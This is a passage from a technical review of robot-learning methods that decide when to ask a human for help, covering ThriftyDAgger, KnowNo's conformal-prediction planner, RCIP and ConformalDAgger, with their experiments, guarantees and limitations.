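ThriftyDAgger needs 0.61 fewer interventions per run but 23.3 more human actions. It burdens the human less only if L is greater than 23.3 ÷ 0.61, or about 38 timesteps. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 52 timesteps against LazyDAgger and 8 against SafeDAgger.

In the user study described below, a human action took about two seconds, so 38 timesteps would last a little over a minute. Someone who has to put down other work and walk across a warehouse could easily need that long. Someone at a remote console who switches windows in ten seconds would have a smaller burden B under HG-DAgger than under ThriftyDAgger.

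These figures leave out failed runs, which Hoque and colleagues excluded because failures run to the time limit and would inflate the counts. But failed runs also take up the supervisor's time. With all training runs included, ThriftyDAgger made 84 requests and HG-DAgger's supervisor intervened 124 times, so the break-even point rises to about 61 timesteps. There is no break-even point against LazyDAgger, which made 82 requests and used only 996 human actions, so its total burden on the supervisor was lower however long a switch took. However, LazyDAgger also produced a weaker policy and completed only 37 of 67 training runs.

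More importantly, B favours HG-DAgger by counting only the steps in which the supervisor controls the robot, although they have to watch it the whole time. A successful HG-DAgger run took 117.4 steps on average, 20.3 of them under human control. If watching counts as much as acting, the burden is 117.4, and ThriftyDAgger's is lower unless a switch takes more than about 84 timesteps. The choice between the two methods therefore depends heavily on whether the supervisor has anything else to do.

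Hoque's group had first calculated such a break-even point for LazyDAgger, calling it the "cutoff latency". They found that LazyDAgger put less burden on the human than SafeDAgger on two of the simulated walking robots if a one-way switch took more than 4.3 and 7.6 timesteps, respectively, and on the third at any switching time. For the real cloth, the break-even point was 0.28 timesteps. These values are much lower than most of ThriftyDAgger's because LazyDAgger's interventions are shorter.

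### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues also tested whether people could do other work while supervising. Ten participants, aged 18 to 37, each oversaw three simulated arms doing the ring task for 350 timesteps per method. With the robot-gated methods, they played Concentration, a game of matching pairs of face-down cards, until a chime signaled a request for help. They then helped the waiting robots in the order of their requests and returned to the game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and did not play.

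| Method | Ring tasks completed | Card pairs found | Robot idle time, in timesteps | Interventions | Human actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 17.7 | 38.4 | 22.1 | 234.1 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 20.9 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 219.5 |
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | – | – | 10.6 | 198.0 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 33.0 | 25.8 | 7.9 | 179.4 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 percent more tasks than with the next best method, and people found 58 percent more pairs. It needed the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so its burden was the lowest in this comparison however long switching took.

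After trying all four methods in random order, participants rated their mental load and frustration from 1 to 5. Both were higher for HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger than for the other two methods, which had similar ratings. People found it hard to keep track of three robots at once. With SafeDAgger, they made little progress in the game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in nearly the same situation.

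The study had only ten participants and sessions of about ten minutes, so it cannot show how supervisors would cope over a working day. The workload was also substantial. On average, people controlled a robot in 179 of the 350 timesteps, or about 60 per robot, so six such robots would have left them no time for the card game. Robots could also wait safely in the queue until someone was free, so a late response only left them idle, whereas a car in moving traffic could not wait safely for help.

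In the last experiment, a surgical robot had to route a red cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only small camera images. After 1,500 steps of training, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 tests and HG-DAgger's in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Behaviour cloning never succeeded. With human help available, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger both succeeded in all 15 tests, and each method had six interventions. The experiment could not show whether ThriftyDAgger would ask for help before a collision, because software kept the robot from moving into the pegs.

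### Knowing what success looks like

The risk score requires a signal that tells the robot whether it has reached the goal, which EnsembleDAgger does not need. In a simulator, a program can check whether the ring is on the peg, but on a real robot, a person or a separate detector has to judge this. The robot must also fail often enough for the network to learn what failure looks like. Li and colleagues object that such failures may be unacceptable in safety-critical work.

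The robot in *Asking for Help* (2023) uses a similar learned estimate of success to decide when to ask. It asks only if the estimate stays below a threshold for more than a set number of camera frames. The researchers chose the threshold and the number of frames by checking, on recorded runs that people had labelled, how many failures the robot would have caught and how many of its requests would have been needed. Unlike a budget, this procedure ties the threshold directly to missed failures and needless requests, but it requires labels.

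ThriftyDAgger has done less well in later comparisons than in its original experiments. In the driving tests by Cai and colleagues, its policies succeeded 58 percent of the time, about as often as EnsembleDAgger's, so the learned risk score brought no visible benefit. On a straight road with traffic cones and one roadblock, ThriftyDAgger was still asking for help along the whole row of obstacles after 2,000 training steps, even in states it had visited often. Cai and colleagues' own system asked for help only close to the cones and the roadblock.

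Li and colleagues tested ThriftyDAgger with human supervisors on a real arm running a large pretrained vision-language-action model. After two rounds of corrections, success rose from 35 to 50 percent at moving bread from a toaster to a bowl, and by 5 points each at putting a marker in a cup and emptying a basket. It fell from 65 to 55 percent at stacking blocks. When they used their own progress-based trigger instead, the final rates were 45 percent for the bread, 40 for the marker, 90 for the basket and 80 for the blocks. Each rate comes from 20 runs, so one run changes it by 5 points.

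They also computed a "return on human effort", the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of runs in which the robot asked for help. A robot that asks in every run and always succeeds scores 0.5. In the last round, ThriftyDAgger scored between 0.42 and 0.56 on the four tasks, and the progress-based trigger scored between 0.59 and 0.77. Supervisors who took over during training kept control until the end of the run, so the comparison covers ThriftyDAgger's rule for asking for help but not its rule for returning control to the robot.

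Dass, Pertsch and colleagues (2022) found another limitation when they applied ThriftyDAgger to many kitchen tasks in *PATO*, where a robot helps people record demonstrations. ThriftyDAgger's original policy could not learn from recordings in which the same situation led to different actions, so they replaced it with PATO's two-level policy before using ThriftyDAgger as a baseline in a study with 16 people. Like ThriftyDAgger, PATO asks for help in novel situations, but its second trigger is uncertainty about the task rather than risk. It predicts several possible next goals and asks for help if they differ too much. For example, after someone has put vegetables in a pan, the pan could go on the stove or in the oven.

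## KnowNo, a language-model planner that asks which option is meant

KnowNo, short for "Know When You Don't Know", asks for help when an instruction is unclear, whereas the robots described so far mostly ask because a movement might go wrong. For example, someone might say "put the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, which is built around a large language model that receives the instruction and a list of the objects in view. The user sets the share of tasks that should succeed, and conformal prediction converts it into a threshold for when the robot asks for help.

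### Five options and their probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence it could write, so the probability of a planned step might seem a natural measure of confidence. It works poorly, because longer sentences get lower probabilities whatever they mean. Two wordings of the same action also split the probability between them. KnowNo therefore turns planning into a multiple-choice question:

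1. The model reads the list of objects, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four different possible next steps.
2. A program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
3. A second prompt asks the model which option is correct. The answer has to be a single letter, and the model's probabilities for the five letters become the scores.
4. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a cut-off. These options form the prediction set.
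5. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person picks the right one from the set, or stops the robot if the right one is missing. If "not listed" is correct, the person supplies the action.

A separate controller turns the chosen step into movements.

Ren and colleagues compared multiple-choice scoring with scoring whole sentences, using a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls. With a target of 85 percent success, when the instruction used odd names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, the robot asked for help in 18 percent of cases with multiple-choice scoring and 32 percent with sentence scoring. The rates were 69 and 82 percent for vague positions such as "next to", and 79 and 100 percent for vague numbers such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length.

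### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

The letter probabilities are not reliable by themselves. A model may give 95 percent probability to answers that are right only 70 percent of the time. Conformal prediction makes up for this without changing the model, but it needs a calibration set of situations like those the robot will face, each labelled with the right answer. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. Labelling them took about an hour and a half for tasks with one decision and four hours for tasks with several.

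For each example, the program computes a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The score is 0.05 if the model gave it 95 percent and 0.97 if the model gave it 3 percent. The program then sorts the scores from smallest to largest. If N is the number of examples and ε the acceptable error rate, it takes the score at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ = ⌈401 × 0.85⌉ = 341

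where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose that the 341st smallest score is 0.90. The program then keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − 0.90 = 0.10.

If the robot's next task comes from the same source as the 400 calibration examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when all the scores are ranked together. The chance that it is no larger than the 341st calibration score is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85 percent. Whenever that happens, the right option has a probability of at least 0.10 and stays in the set. This argument holds however good or bad the language model is.

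The table applies the cut-off to two instructions, with invented probabilities.

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Put the metal bowl on the stove | 0.03 | 0.01 |
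| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.01 |

For the first instruction, two options reach 0.10, so the robot asks which bowl to use. For the second, only the plastic bowl does, so the robot acts without asking.

A stricter target can make the robot ask unnecessary questions. With an acceptable error rate of 5 percent, the program takes the 381st score. If that score is 0.97, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.03. The robot then asks about the metal bowl even though the person said "plastic".

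### Allowing for an unlucky calibration set

The 85 percent figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. A robot uses one set for many tasks, and that set may happen to contain too many easy examples. With 400 examples and the 341st score as the threshold, nearly half of all possible sets would give a true rate below 85 percent, and about one in a hundred would give a rate below 81 percent.

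Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter, "dataset-conditional" version. It relies on the known result that the share of new cases in which the prediction set contains the right option varies with the calibration set, following a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v. Here v is (N + 1) times the error rate used in calibration, rounded down. They lowered that error rate until 99 percent of the distribution lay above the target.

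With 400 examples, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11 percent to be 99 percent sure of staying within 15 percent. The cut-off moves from the 341st score to the 357th, so more options stay in the set and the robot asks more questions.

### Plans with several steps

If a robot had an independent 85 percent chance of being right at each step, it would complete only 61 percent of three-step tasks. But the steps are not independent, because what the robot sees at the second step depends on what it did at the first. The ranking argument therefore doesn't apply, since it requires examples drawn separately from the same source.

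KnowNo avoids both problems by treating a whole task as one example. During calibration, the task's confidence is the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. If those probabilities are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.90, the task's confidence is 0.35 and its nonconformity score is 0.65. When the robot later works on a new task, it applies the resulting cut-off at each step without knowing the later steps. Checking each step is equivalent to checking the whole task, because the lowest probability reaches the cut-off only if all the others do.

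The guarantee still holds when a real robot makes mistakes, even though the calibration tasks contain only correct earlier steps. The robot stays on a correct path, alone or with help, until the right option is first missing from the prediction set, and the calculation already counts that as a failure.

The drawback is that the robot asks for help more often in long tasks, even at easy steps. With more steps, a low probability is more likely to occur at one of them, and that lowers the cut-off for every step.

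Sometimes several options are acceptable, as when a person asks for a soda and would take either of two sodas. KnowNo then calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability. The guarantee holds only if the person chooses the acceptable option that the robot ranks highest.

### What the guarantee covers

With help, the robot completes at least the chosen share of tasks if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the person answers correctly, the list of objects is accurate, and the robot can carry out the steps it plans.

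The guaranteed success rate is an average over all tasks. If half the instructions were clear and half unclear, a robot could meet an 85 percent target by completing every clear task and only 70 percent of the unclear ones. The guarantee also sets no separate minimum for tasks the robot does without asking, where nobody checks its choice.

The coverage guarantee does not limit the number of questions KnowNo asks. A planner with useless scores could reach any coverage target by keeping all five options and asking every time. If the model's probabilities are accurate, conformal prediction produces the smallest average set of any method with the same coverage. But the robot interrupts the person once whether the set has two options or five, so small sets do not necessarily mean few requests. Ren and colleagues suggest that future versions could maximise the number of sets with a single option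 instead.

### Sorting food and working in a kitchen

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on three real robots, using Google's PaLM 2 as the language model. One robot had two arms and received only ambiguous instructions, such as a request to pass an object without saying which side the person was on. It asked for help in 9 of 10 trials and succeeded in 9. Of the other two robots, one sorted food and the other worked in a kitchen. On these, the researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule called Simple Set, which adds options from the most probable downwards until their probabilities reach a chosen total. They adjusted this total until both methods planned correctly at the same rate in simulation, so that they could compare how often each asked for help.

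| Task and method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | none |

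In the sorting task, an arm placed three toy foods on two plates according to a person's likes and dislikes. The instruction revealed only some of these preferences. The target success rate was 75 percent. KnowNo planned correctly in 76 percent of 50 trials and completed 74 percent, because one grasp failed. It asked for help less often than Simple Set, but it still finished only four trials without asking. Many of its questions were probably unavoidable, since the planner could only guess at unstated preferences, such as whether the person liked waffles.

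The kitchen robot fetched, stored and threw away objects from a counter, with a target success rate of 85 percent. Its plans met the target, but its task completion rate fell 9 points short. The guarantee covers the choice of step, not the movement, and only about 86 percent of movements worked. The robot would have needed correct plans nearly 99 percent of the time to complete 85 percent of tasks with such a controller.

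GPT-3.5 was a worse planner than PaLM 2 and tended to choose the letters D and E over A and B. Calibration compensated by lowering the cut-off. The plans were still correct in 87 percent of cases, but the robot asked for help in 86 percent of cases, compared with 67 percent with PaLM 2. Ren and colleagues did not test the GPT-3.5 version on the real robot.

Some of KnowNo's successes without help were luck. In one case, the instruction was "Put the soda in the drawer", but there were two sodas on the counter, a Coke and a Sprite, and two drawers. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the person wanted. It would not have asked for help even if the person had wanted the Sprite or the middle drawer. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers.

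### Needless questions

A help rate of 67 percent could mean that most instructions were unclear or that the planner was too cautious. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) distinguished these cases by labelling each instruction as clear or ambiguous. They measured how often a robot asked about clear instructions, and how often it was wrong or overconfident when it acted without help.

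Liang and colleagues' own planner reasons about an instruction before scoring the options. They first gave a language model 400 tasks with the right answers and had it explain why those answers were right. For a new task, the planner adds the three most similar of these tasks, with their explanations, to the prompt. They tested it with and without a conformal cut-off on 200 household instructions, some of which involved hazards such as a plastic tray in an oven. All the figures below are for GPT-4, with a target of 85 percent for the two conformal methods.

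| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked, clear tasks only | Wrong or overconfident when acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective, conformal | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective, no cut-off | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

KnowNo asked for help with half of the clear instructions, but more than a third of the decisions it made without help were bad. Neither fault showed in its overall success rate. Its questions were often poor, because the options it offered exactly matched the valid ones in only 37.5 percent of cases. A person who wanted a soda, for example, might have to choose between Coke, Sprite and an apple.

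The version without conformal prediction, in which the model lists the options it considers valid, had the best results. Part of the gap between it and the calibrated version comes from the 85 percent target, because calibration discards options until about 15 percent of the sets lack the right one. Without conformal prediction, though, the user has no guarantee and cannot choose a success rate. Liang and colleagues call the gap a limitation that future work should reduce.

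KnowNo also asked for help less often with a stronger language model. On the same instructions, it succeeded in 84.5 percent of cases with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it asked in 94 percent of cases with GPT-3.5 and 77.5 percent with GPT-4. Both models are now years old, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would need to ask. Although a better model can work out that a metal bowl doesn't belong in a microwave, it would still have to ask which of two identical drawers someone means.

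Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained the planner to need smaller prediction sets. Their planner was a small language model, Gemma 3 with one billion parameters, which moved an agent around a simulated grid to follow instructions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". During training, they recomputed the conformal cut-off at regular intervals. If the right option was in the set, they penalised the model by the amount by which the highest-scoring wrong option exceeded the cut-off. They applied no such penalty when the right option was missing, so that the model would learn to be right before it learned to be decisive.

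With a target of 95 percent, the planner asked for help at every step when its model was untrained. Ordinary training reduced this to 12.7 percent of steps, and the added penalty reduced it to 9.7 percent. The share of missions completed without questions rose from 41.2 to 49.8 percent. Most of the reduction in requests came from making the planner more competent. The penalty helped more when the target was looser. It cut requests from 3.7 to 1.0 percent of steps at a target of 85 percent, but only from 14.4 to 13.3 percent at a target of 96 percent.

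### A limit on the help rate

KnowNo lets the user choose an error rate, but not how often the robot asks for help. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents RCIP, a planner that lets the user limit both. RCIP predicts what the person might want, works out the best robot action for each possibility, and adds up the probabilities of all the wishes that lead to the same action. If a carrot goes into the same bin whether the person is sorting "vegetables" or "produce", uncertainty between the two does not make the robot ask.

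RCIP adjusts both the cut-off and the temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more even or more extreme. For each combination, a statistical test on 400 calibration examples checks whether the error rate and the help rate are both within the user's limits. The robot may use only combinations that pass. If none passes, the user learns before deployment that this predictor cannot meet both limits.

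In tasks with several steps, the robot may ask for help more often than the nominal limit. A wrong action can put it in situations that the calibration did not include, so the error limit has to be added to the help limit. With nominal limits of 15 percent for errors and 20 percent for help, the robot might ask in up to 35 percent of tasks.

How much RCIP reduced asking depended on how predictable people were. In one simulation, a robot car and a car with a simulated human driver had to cross a room through five narrow hallways. RCIP asked the driver which hallway they would take in 27 percent of runs, compared with 58 percent for KnowNo, and succeeded almost as often (86 percent compared with 87). In a simulated house, RCIP never asked and succeeded in 86 percent of runs, while KnowNo asked in 58 percent and succeeded in 88 percent. When a real robot arm sorted household items by a rule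 it had to infer from examples, RCIP asked in 87 percent of runs, compared with 98 percent for KnowNo.

Lidard and colleagues also gave RCIP successively better predictors of the hallway driver. The rate of help fell from 27 percent to 4 percent and then to zero, while the success rate rose from 86 percent to 87 percent and then to 100 percent. The same procedure can therefore adapt to better models without being redesigned, provided that someone repeats the calibration.

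### New scenes, wrong answers and unseen objects

Ren and colleagues drew their calibration and test tasks from the same generator, so their experiments met the first condition of the guarantee by design. A robot in a home would encounter objects and phrasings missing from the calibration tasks. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 new scenes and instructions. With GPT-3.5, its success rate fell to 80 percent, 5 points below its target, although it asked for help in 86 percent of cases. With GPT-4, the success rate stayed at 85 percent.

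In a separate test of 200 safety-critical scenarios with GPT-4, KnowNo succeeded in 83 percent, but 64 percent of its prediction sets contained a potentially unsafe option. The guarantee requires the set to include the right option but does not restrict the other options, so a tired person choosing from the set could approve something dangerous.

Wang and colleagues found no loss of reliability when they replaced the keys and balls in their grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. With the original threshold, the planner produced correct plans in 98.1 percent of 80 missions and asked for help at 6 percent of steps. This was a mild test, though, because the types of mission stayed the same. ConformalDAgger instead updates its threshold while the robot is in use.

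The assumption that people answer correctly has received less attention. RCIP makes it too, and also assumes that the person's wish is on a fixed list and that they can put it into words. If people answered one question in twenty incorrectly, a robot that asked once in 67 percent of its tasks would lose up to about 3 percentage points in its success rate. Asking more often increases the loss, because there are more answers to get wrong and people may stop reading the options carefully.

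Perception errors are harder to catch, because the language model receives only a written list of objects. If the camera software reports one bowl where there are two, the instruction looks clear and the robot does not ask for help. In their sorting experiment, Ren and colleagues found that their object detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they changed the scenarios to avoid placing such items together.

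Missing observations have the same effect as wrong ones. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) gives the example of an elderly person who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet, and a robot that may answer that it is dry without having looked. The paper introduces AbstainEQA, a benchmark that pairs clear questions with ambiguous ones to test whether a robot withholds an answer when it should.

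More recent methods account for the robot's movements in calibration. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) sets the threshold for calling an expert by running complete tasks and recording whether they succeed. Dropping a bowl therefore counts as a failure, as choosing the wrong bowl does. KnowNo could not account for dropped bowls because it was calibrated on labelled answers. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) also includes the robot's physical ability in its calibration.

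### Do planners notice that an instruction is unclear?

A prediction set should be larger when an instruction is ambiguous. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that differ in one detail. In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass mug. The robot is told to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug" in one instruction and "a mug" in the other.

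They also distinguished ambiguities that call for a question from those that usually do not. A robot should ask which mug a person prefers, but it should rarely need to ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, since the answer is common sense. In a third group, such as choosing a plate for the microwave, a wrong guess could be dangerous, so asking is more acceptable even when the answer seems obvious.

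Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two other conformal methods with four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. All three methods did poorly. The tests used pairs of instructions, one clear and one unclear, and KnowNo kept more options for the unclear one in at most 40 percent of pairs, whichever model it used. The robot typically asked for help either almost always or almost never. A much simpler method, in which the model outputs one action and labels it "certain" or "uncertain", captured the person's intention more often in most of the comparisons.

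These results do not contradict KnowNo's guarantee, which covers whether the right option is in the set, not whether the set's size reflects the wording. Ivanova and colleagues also scored answers by looking for key words, so their figures are not comparable with KnowNo's success rates. When they repeated KnowNo's original kitchen test with GPT-3.5, KnowNo succeeded in 79 percent of 300 tasks and asked for help in 80 percent, which they consider consistent with the original results. They suspect that KnowNo looked good in its original tests because the instructions were short and uniform and the scene had only three or four objects.

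KnowNo also limits each question to a choice from one list. The robot in *Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) can hold a conversation of several turns before it acts, which suits requests that one answer would not settle. *CLARA* (2026) also asks clarifying questions about vague commands. Unless specifically guided to ask, the vision-language models in its experiments tended to overestimate how well they understood, and often produced something quite different from what the person wanted. *CLARA* tested the quality of visual results and has not yet extended the method to moving robots.

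Newer agents still guess when a request is ambiguous. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests software agents that operate websites for a person while receiving video from that person's point of view. In one part, four agents attempted 28 tasks in which they could ask for clarification, and they selected the right item in 78 of the 112 runs. A review found that in 69 of those 78 runs, the agent chose while at least two items still fitted the request. Only three had received a clarifying answer first.

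These lucky choices resemble KnowNo's top drawer example and cannot be identified from a success rate alone. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore scores the decision to ask separately from the outcome. Its benchmarks build on existing online shopping and simulated household tasks and deliberately leave half of the instructions incomplete. Each task is labeled for whether information is missing, so an agent makes an error if it asks about a complete instruction or fails to ask about an incomplete one.

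## ConformalDAgger, which moves its threshold when the supervisor changes

KnowNo sets its cut-off once, and its guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the calibration examples. That condition may fail when a robot works with one person for weeks and the person finds a better way to do the job. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that has learned to wipe a marker line off a whiteboard with a straight stroke, while its supervisor now prefers a zigzag. The paper's method, ConformalDAgger, adjusts the robot's uncertainty each time the supervisor supplies an action.

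### The same scene with a different answer

When the supervisor switches to a zigzag, the board, the line and the sponge look the same as they did in training. The networks in an ensemble trained on straight strokes still agree on a straight stroke, so EnsembleDAgger does not ask for help. The supervisor's corrections go into the training data, but they do not affect the uncertainty score until someone retrains the networks. Firouzkouhi and colleagues, whose method requests labels in unfamiliar states, call ConformalDAgger complementary to their method because it is designed to cope with a changing supervisor rather than to save labels.

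Reweighting old calibration data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) studied world models whose prediction sets were meant to contain the true outcome 90 percent of the time. When a new policy led to different states and actions, the sets contained it only 55 percent of the time. Giving more weight to calibration examples that resembled the new situations raised coverage to about 91 percent. But reweighting assumes that the same input still has the same outcomes. In the whiteboard example, the right action changes while the input stays the same, so the robot needs new labels.

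### Wider after a miss, narrower after a hit

ConformalDAgger puts an interval around the robot's predicted action, with a margin on each side for each coordinate. When the supervisor supplies an action, the robot checks whether it falls inside. A margin grows after a miss and shrinks slightly after a hit. Statisticians call this online conformal prediction. If a label arrives at every timestep, the update is

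q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(err_t − α)

where q_t is the margin, γ is a step size, err_t is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and α is the target miss rate. With α at 0.1, a miss adds 0.9γ and a hit subtracts 0.1γ. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the margin holds steady only if one label in ten is a miss.

Supervisors rarely label every timestep. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the update to

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ/p_t)(err_t − α) × obs_t

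Here obs_t is 1 if a label arrived and 0 otherwise, and p_t is the probability that one would arrive. Without a label, the margin stays the same. Dividing by p_t makes up for the missing labels. If labels arrive at one timestep in five, each one moves the margin five times as far, so the average movement is the same as with full labelling.

Suppose the margin to the right of the robot's predicted position is 5 centimetres, γ is 1 centimetre, α is 0.1 and p_t is 0.2. The supervisor moves the sponge 8 centimetres to the right of the predicted position, which is a miss. At the next label, the supervisor is 6 centimetres to the right of the predicted position, which is now a hit because the margin has widened.

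- After the miss: 5 + (1/0.2) × (1 − 0.1) = 9.5 centimetres
- After the hit: 9.5 + (1/0.2) × (0 − 0.1) = 9.0 centimetres

The robot asks for help when the overall size of the interval exceeds a limit, τ. Researchers in conformal prediction call q_t the threshold, and it changes while τ stays fixed. When the robot asks, a label is certain to arrive, so p_t is 1 and a further miss would add only 0.9 centimetres to q_t.

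The size of the interval depends on past labels, not on what the robot currently sees. After several labels fall outside the interval, the robot is uncertain everywhere, including in parts of the task that the supervisor still does the old way. An unfamiliar object has no effect until a label falls outside the interval.

### A promise about the average

The method guarantees that, over a long run, the miss rate approaches α, even if the supervisor changes in an arbitrary way. With a fixed step size and a constant p, the gap between the two after T timesteps is at most

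(B + γ/p) / (γT)

where B is the largest possible error. If B is 20 centimetres in the example above, the gap is at most 25/T. After 1,000 timesteps, the miss rate must be between 7.5 and 12.5 percent, but after 100 it could still be as high as 35 percent. ConformalDAgger resets its margins at the start of each episode, and the simulated runs described below lasted at most 100 timesteps, so the guarantee promises little within any one of them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots usually work over short periods and rely on their experiments to show that the method is still useful.

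The guarantee also does not apply to any particular moment. Zhao and colleagues tested the update on Amazon's share price, revealing the true price only 10 percent of the time. With one prediction model, the intervals contained 90.2 percent of prices, almost exactly the target, but the longest run of consecutive misses averaged 28.8. A robot with the same record could be wrong throughout a delicate movement and still have an acceptable average.

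*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) describes the intermittent method's coverage as an expected value over which labels happen to arrive, so the average coverage in a single run may fall below that value. As with KnowNo, the guarantee does not limit how often the robot asks for help.

### Moving the cup's destination

In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to the place its supervisor wanted. The supervisor, a program, gave ten demonstrations and later changed the destination. The robot went through 15 training episodes of two runs each and retrained after every episode. At each timestep, the supervisor had a 20 percent chance of supplying an action without being asked.

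Before the destination changed, the supervisor intervened at about 20 percent of timesteps with ConformalDAgger, so the robot rarely asked for help. In the episode when it changed, the share rose to about 60 percent, while with EnsembleDAgger it stayed near 30 percent. The robot also asked less with SafeDAgger than with ConformalDAgger, and more with LazyDAgger. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy followed the new supervisor more closely than EnsembleDAgger's did.

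ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 40 percent and settled at 20 percent, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 100 percent and settled at 40 percent. The comparison is rough because an ensemble has no prediction interval, and the researchers substituted three times its standard deviation. ConformalDAgger's final rate was still twice the 10 percent target they set in their other experiments.

The advantage was smaller for other kinds of change. When the destination moved in three stages, ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than EnsembleDAgger only at the middle stage, although its policy still adapted faster on average. The two performed about equally when the supervisor did not change, and when only the robot's starting position changed. They also adapted equally quickly when the supervisor volunteered an action at 90 percent of timesteps. But if the supervisor's goal stayed the same,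 such frequent labels produced a long series of hits, which made ConformalDAgger's intervals too narrow and pushed its miss rate above the target.

Zhao and colleagues still had to choose τ by hand. They used 0.06, and at that value the robot asked for help only occasionally before the change. At 0.03, both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger asked at 70 to 80 percent of timesteps from the first episode. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the change, while ConformalDAgger's miss rate varied little for values of τ up to 0.15. At 0.18 and above, ConformalDAgger could also stop asking.

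Another simulation used ThriftyDAgger's task of threading a ring onto a peg. The initial policy was poor, so the supervisor's actions often fell outside the intervals. ConformalDAgger asked for help more often than the baselines and later succeeded more often without help, whether or not the researchers had moved the peg. A large interval can therefore mean that the robot is bad at the task, even if the supervisor has not changed.

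### From a straight stroke to a zigzag

For the whiteboard experiment, a person used a virtual-reality controller to demonstrate a straight wipe 50 times on a real robot arm. The robot learned a diffusion policy that took images from two cameras and predicted the next 16 positions and orientations of its hand. Before retraining, it did the task 25 times with the supervisor available. The target miss rate was 10 percent, the margins started at 0.01 and τ was 0.07. At each intervention, the person controlled the robot for 16 timesteps, or about a second, and handed control back unless the robot asked again.

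When the supervisor kept wiping in a straight line, shaky hand movements widened the intervals somewhat, but never enough to trigger a request in the run that Zhao and colleagues examined closely. After the supervisor switched to a zigzag, the intervals passed the limit about halfway through a run. The robot's requests added up to about 35 timesteps of human control.

With EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger, the robot asked for help only slightly more often than before. Since the robot had a single diffusion policy, the researchers replaced the ensemble with three samples from that policy and measured how much the samples varied. The researchers suspect that the original demonstrations were nearly identical while the sponge touched the board and more varied on the way there. Uncertainty learned from those demonstrations would then be lowest where the supervisor had changed strategy. They did not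 test this explanation. With LazyDAgger, the robot did not ask for help in every run, and it collected less data on the new stroke than with ConformalDAgger. When it did ask, the pattern of requests was similar.

After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy moved the sponge in a more distinct zigzag than the policies of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did. Zhao and colleagues judged this from the sponge's paths and did not report success rates, so the experiment is better evidence about when the robot asks for help than about how well it cleans.

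They also kept only the 6,000 most recent training examples, so that old straight strokes would eventually drop out. Training on contradictory styles can make a robot much less reliable. In *Improving Robotic Imitation Learning via Trajectory Standardization* (2026), a large robot policy succeeded at a stacking task 48.6 percent of the time after training on 150 demonstrations from one person, but only 22.2 percent of the time when three people gave 50 each. A supervisor who changes style halfway through could cause the same conflict if the robot kept all its data, as DAgger does.

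### Where the first label comes from

With ConformalDAgger, the robot asks for help when its intervals are wide, but they widen only when a label shows that the robot was wrong. If the intervals start narrow and nobody intervenes, they stay narrow, and the robot keeps wiping in a straight line without asking for help.

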